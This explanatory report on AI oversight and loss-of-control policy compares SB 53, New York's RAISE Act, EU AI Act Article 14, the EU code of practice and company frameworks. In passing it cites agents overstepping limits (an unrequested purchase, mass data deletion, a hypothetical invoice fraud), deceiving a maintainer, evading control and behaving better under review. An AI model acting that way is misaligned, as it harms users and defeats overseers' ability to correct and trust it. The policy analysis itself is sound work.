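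*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that AI can make a state more powerful while making its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. A supplier could refuse service, just as an army could refuse orders. But it is much easier to secure one supplier's cooperation than the support of 100,000 soldiers, and a leader who controlled the computers and the models might not need the supplier for long.

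AI could also make a coup harder. Davidson and colleagues recommend AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups, outside checks for secret loyalties, and military systems from several independent suppliers. They also want no single person to command enough military AI to seize power. If these measures worked, robots that refused illegal orders could be a stronger safeguard than soldiers who might obey out of fear.

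### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system could cause a disaster if it failed. This state would result from similar pressures but could end more suddenly. They think solving alignment would not remove the danger, because nobody can guarantee that an advanced system will never malfunction.

Stix and colleagues describe a malfunction in which a rare string of text made older OpenAI models explain the word "distribute". They conclude that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because each change in a system's abilities, access or use creates another chance of failure.

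The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Malfunctions are almost certain, but most of them, like the strange answer about "distribute", would not cause a disaster. If a state of vulnerability means that any malfunction would cause a disaster, society may never reach it. If it means that only certain malfunctions would, many others could happen without people losing control. Being unable to prove that the chance of disaster is zero does not show that it is high.

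The risk of losing control depends heavily on how well safeguards contain each failure. If powerful AI systems have 100 serious malfunctions a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past every safeguard, the chance of losing control within a century is about 63 percent. Lowering the chance per malfunction to 1 in 1 million would reduce that to about 1 percent. Stix and colleagues accept that strong safeguards might hold off a loss of control indefinitely.

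The conclusion is more convincing for bounded loss of control, which people can eventually contain. At least one such failure seems likely over many decades. Human extinction would require a much longer chain of failures, and the argument gives little reason to expect it.

Stix and colleagues call it implausible that society will avoid a state of vulnerability, given the economic and military pressure to use AI more widely, but they also call avoiding it the most robust response. These claims can both be true if people can resist that pressure in the most dangerous settings, for example by refusing to let one system control a whole power grid.

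## How laws and company policies treat autonomy and oversight

Lawmakers can base a rule on what an AI system can do or on whether a person supervised what it did. For example, they might require extra safeguards for any model that can break into a bank's computers, or they might write a rule that applies when an agent moves the bank's money unsupervised.

Developers can test a model's capabilities before they release it, so rules based on capability can take effect before any harm occurs. Rules based on supervision can cover weak agents with too much access, which capability rules miss. But developers often don't know how closely their customers will supervise an agent, and someone has to define what counts as supervision. Most current rules use both approaches.

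### California's SB 53

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), starts with a rough stand-in for capability. It covers developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It then defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

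- Give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

Lack of oversight is therefore part of the definition of only one kind of catastrophic risk. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon counts as one no matter how closely that person supervises it. The threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, which set it at more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

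Suppose a debt collection company leaves an agent running unsupervised. The agent finds that false invoices bring in money faster than real ones, and it tricks customers into paying $1.2 billion. If a human did this, it would be theft by false pretence, which the Act covers. The case falls just inside the Act's definition if the risk was foreseeable and material.

If the company's finance director reads the invoices, knows they are false and approves them, the customers lose the same $1.2 billion. But this case falls just outside the definition, because a person supervised the theft and the agent did not evade anyone's control. The director could still go to prison under ordinary criminal law.

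The wording therefore separates crimes that an AI system commits alone from crimes that people commit with its help. A dangerous arrangement can fall outside this part of the definition because the Act does not specify that the oversight must come from someone who wants to prevent harm. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the hackers themselves approved the important steps, so a similar campaign that did over $1 billion in damage might not count.

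Many real cases would be harder to classify. A clerk who approves 4,000 of the agent's invoices in an eight-hour day has about seven seconds for each. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the clerk knows too little to be an effective overseer, but the California Legislature did not define "meaningful", so a court could still find the oversight meaningful. An expensive mistake also might not count. If an agent accidentally deleted $1 billion worth of data, as the PocketOS agent did on a much smaller scale, the deletion would not be theft, and a court would have to decide whether it was a cyberattack.

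The definition in SB 53 mainly determines what developers must plan for and report. It does not ban unsupervised agents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months by default.

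All developers of these models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve actual harm, except when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agent in the UK cyber tests probably would not qualify, because it deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer and caused no known harm.

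### New York's RAISE Act

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Judging the model's conduct as if a human had done it let lawmakers avoid the question of whether an AI system can intend anything.

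Lawmakers have since replaced that text. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

| | 2025 version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| What people failed to do | Intervene | Oversee, intervene or supervise |
| Conduct without people | Any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
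| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm | Banned | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The change from "intervention" to "oversight, intervention, or supervision" could affect what the definition covers. Suppose an employee watches an agent's log all day, understands it and could stop the agent, but never intervenes, and the agent commits a huge theft. The theft would probably count under the 2025 wording because nobody intervened. Under the amended wording, a developer could argue that the employee supervised the agent, which would take the theft outside that part of the definition.

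The 2025 version also required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. This requirement would have fitted the UK tests better. The amended Act replaces it with California's list of incidents but keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

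### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates oversight more directly. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

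- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Under Article 14, the recruiter whose software selects five of 200 applicants would need more than a stop button. The recruiter would also need to know where the software tends to fail, understand why it ranked people as it did, and be able to put a rejected applicant back on the list. Article 14 does not require the recruiter to approve every rejection individually. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts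 on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

These abilities overlap with two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions: the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to use that power well. But the list doesn't cover the overseer's motives. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could have all five abilities but little reason to use them.

Awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. This criticism seems right, because an employer who gives one recruiter 2,000 applications a day creates much of the problem, and an on-screen warning will not give the recruiter more time to review each one.

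None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Standalone systems must comply from 2 December 2027 and systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Even then, an agent that repairs a shop's checkout page would probably not count as high-risk.

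### The EU code of practice

The EU has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and developers can follow a voluntary code as one way to comply. The code's lead drafters said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected the safety rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists 37 possible sources of large-scale risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies, and 13 affordances and other circumstances. The capabilities include operating autonomously, evading human oversight, manipulating people and automating AI research. The code lists the "level of human oversight" separately, among the circumstances, along with access to tools and critical infrastructure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who follow the code must consider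 more than a model's capabilities.

Listing oversight separately is useful because a developer that follows the code should consider removing an approval step from its coding agent as a source of risk. A test of the model's abilities would not detect that change. However, the code does not set a minimum level of oversight.

Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. The European Commission defines manipulation to include targeting "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, so the definition covers an agent that misleads the one official whose approval it needs.

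### Company thresholds

SB 53 lets large developers choose their own capability thresholds. The table compares frameworks that three companies published in 2025: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September). The companies revise these documents often, so some thresholds may have changed since.

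| Company | Autonomy | AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Studies long-range autonomy, but sets no threshold for it | Has the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant; at a higher level, fully automates AI research | No longer tracked |
| Anthropic | No separate threshold | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher; at a higher level, dramatically speeds up AI progress | No threshold |
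| Google DeepMind | Reasons well enough to undermine human control if the company adds no safeguards | Substantially speeds up AI progress; separately, fully automates the work of any of Google's AI research teams | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

The AI research thresholds concern what a model can do or how much it speeds up research, whether or not anyone supervises it. Once a model reaches a threshold, oversight is one of the safeguards a company may use. Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold is explicitly about what could happen without further safeguards. It is sensible to assess the danger before considering oversight, because a company that assumed good oversight from the start would overlook customers who switch it off.

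OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of its framework but stopped in April 2025. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for how models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Under the new version, OpenAI would track only risks that met several criteria, including that the harm be severe and measurable.

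This decision gets some support from the later field experiment, in which eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed political opinions. But a ban on political campaigning doesn't address an agent that persuades a manager to release a payment. The EU code and Google DeepMind's threshold cover that risk better.

### Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes itself as "not a policy document" and is not binding. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing agents in a companion report, drawing on company practice, research and government guidance. Principle 10, on human oversight, starts from the claim that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action".

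The principle instead calls for human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. Singapore's own guidance suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and actions beyond any limits the user has set.

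OpenAI's Operator already used a scheme of this kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, the agent had to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, needed a person actively watching on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Operator's unrequested purchase shows that such a scheme can fail when the agent has to recognise that it should ask. Principle 8, on interruptibility, is more robust in this respect because it requires stop controls that work outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot tamper with them.

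Principle 10 also holds that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". People would relax approval requirements only after an agent had proved reliable. How long this takes depends on how rare a mistake must be. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a certain mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions, an owner needs to observe about 30,000 independent actions without one, which would take a month at 1,000 actions a day. If the limit were 1 in a million, it would take more than eight years at the same rate.

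An agent's record can therefore justify letting it make small, common decisions, but hardly ever decisions that risk a rare disaster. The record is weaker evidence if the developer replaces the model, the owner gives the agent a new kind of task, or the agent behaves better when it expects a review. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their principles deal with agents that are compromised, misused or faulty, and do not address an agent that works as designed but effectively pursues the wrong goals.

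### Approval or the ability to intervene?

In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic argued against rules that require people to approve every action an agent takes. It said such rules would slow work down without necessarily making it safer, and that people's ability to intervene when necessary matters more.

Anthropic sells agents that are more valuable when they work without interruption, so it gains if lawmakers accept its argument. Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity, which also sell agents, have made similar arguments to the US government. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft wants agents to refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person, while Perplexity and Anthropic warn that users who see too many approval requests stop examining them. Independent research on automation supports that warning.

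The time required is another strong reason to focus review on irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a careful review of each takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take over 33 hours, so one person approving every action would have to skim. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8 percent of actions looked irreversible. At that rate, the agent would take eight such actions a day, and reviewing them would take 16 minutes.

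However, the ability to intervene is of little use when the harm is done in seconds, as it was at PocketOS. Requiring approval beforehand can help in such cases, but the approval process needs protection even when few actions require approval. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Anthropic's position is therefore convincing for actions people can undo, but not for fast, irreversible ones. A sensible rule would require approval for irreversible actions and a working way to stop the agent for everything else. Its effectiveness would depend heavily on who classifies the actions, because deleting an old file may be harmless in one folder and ruinous in another.

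Companies could satisfy either kind of rule with oversight in name only. Regulators could require them to test their overseers with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and to report the results. None of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or Article 14 explicitly requires such a test.
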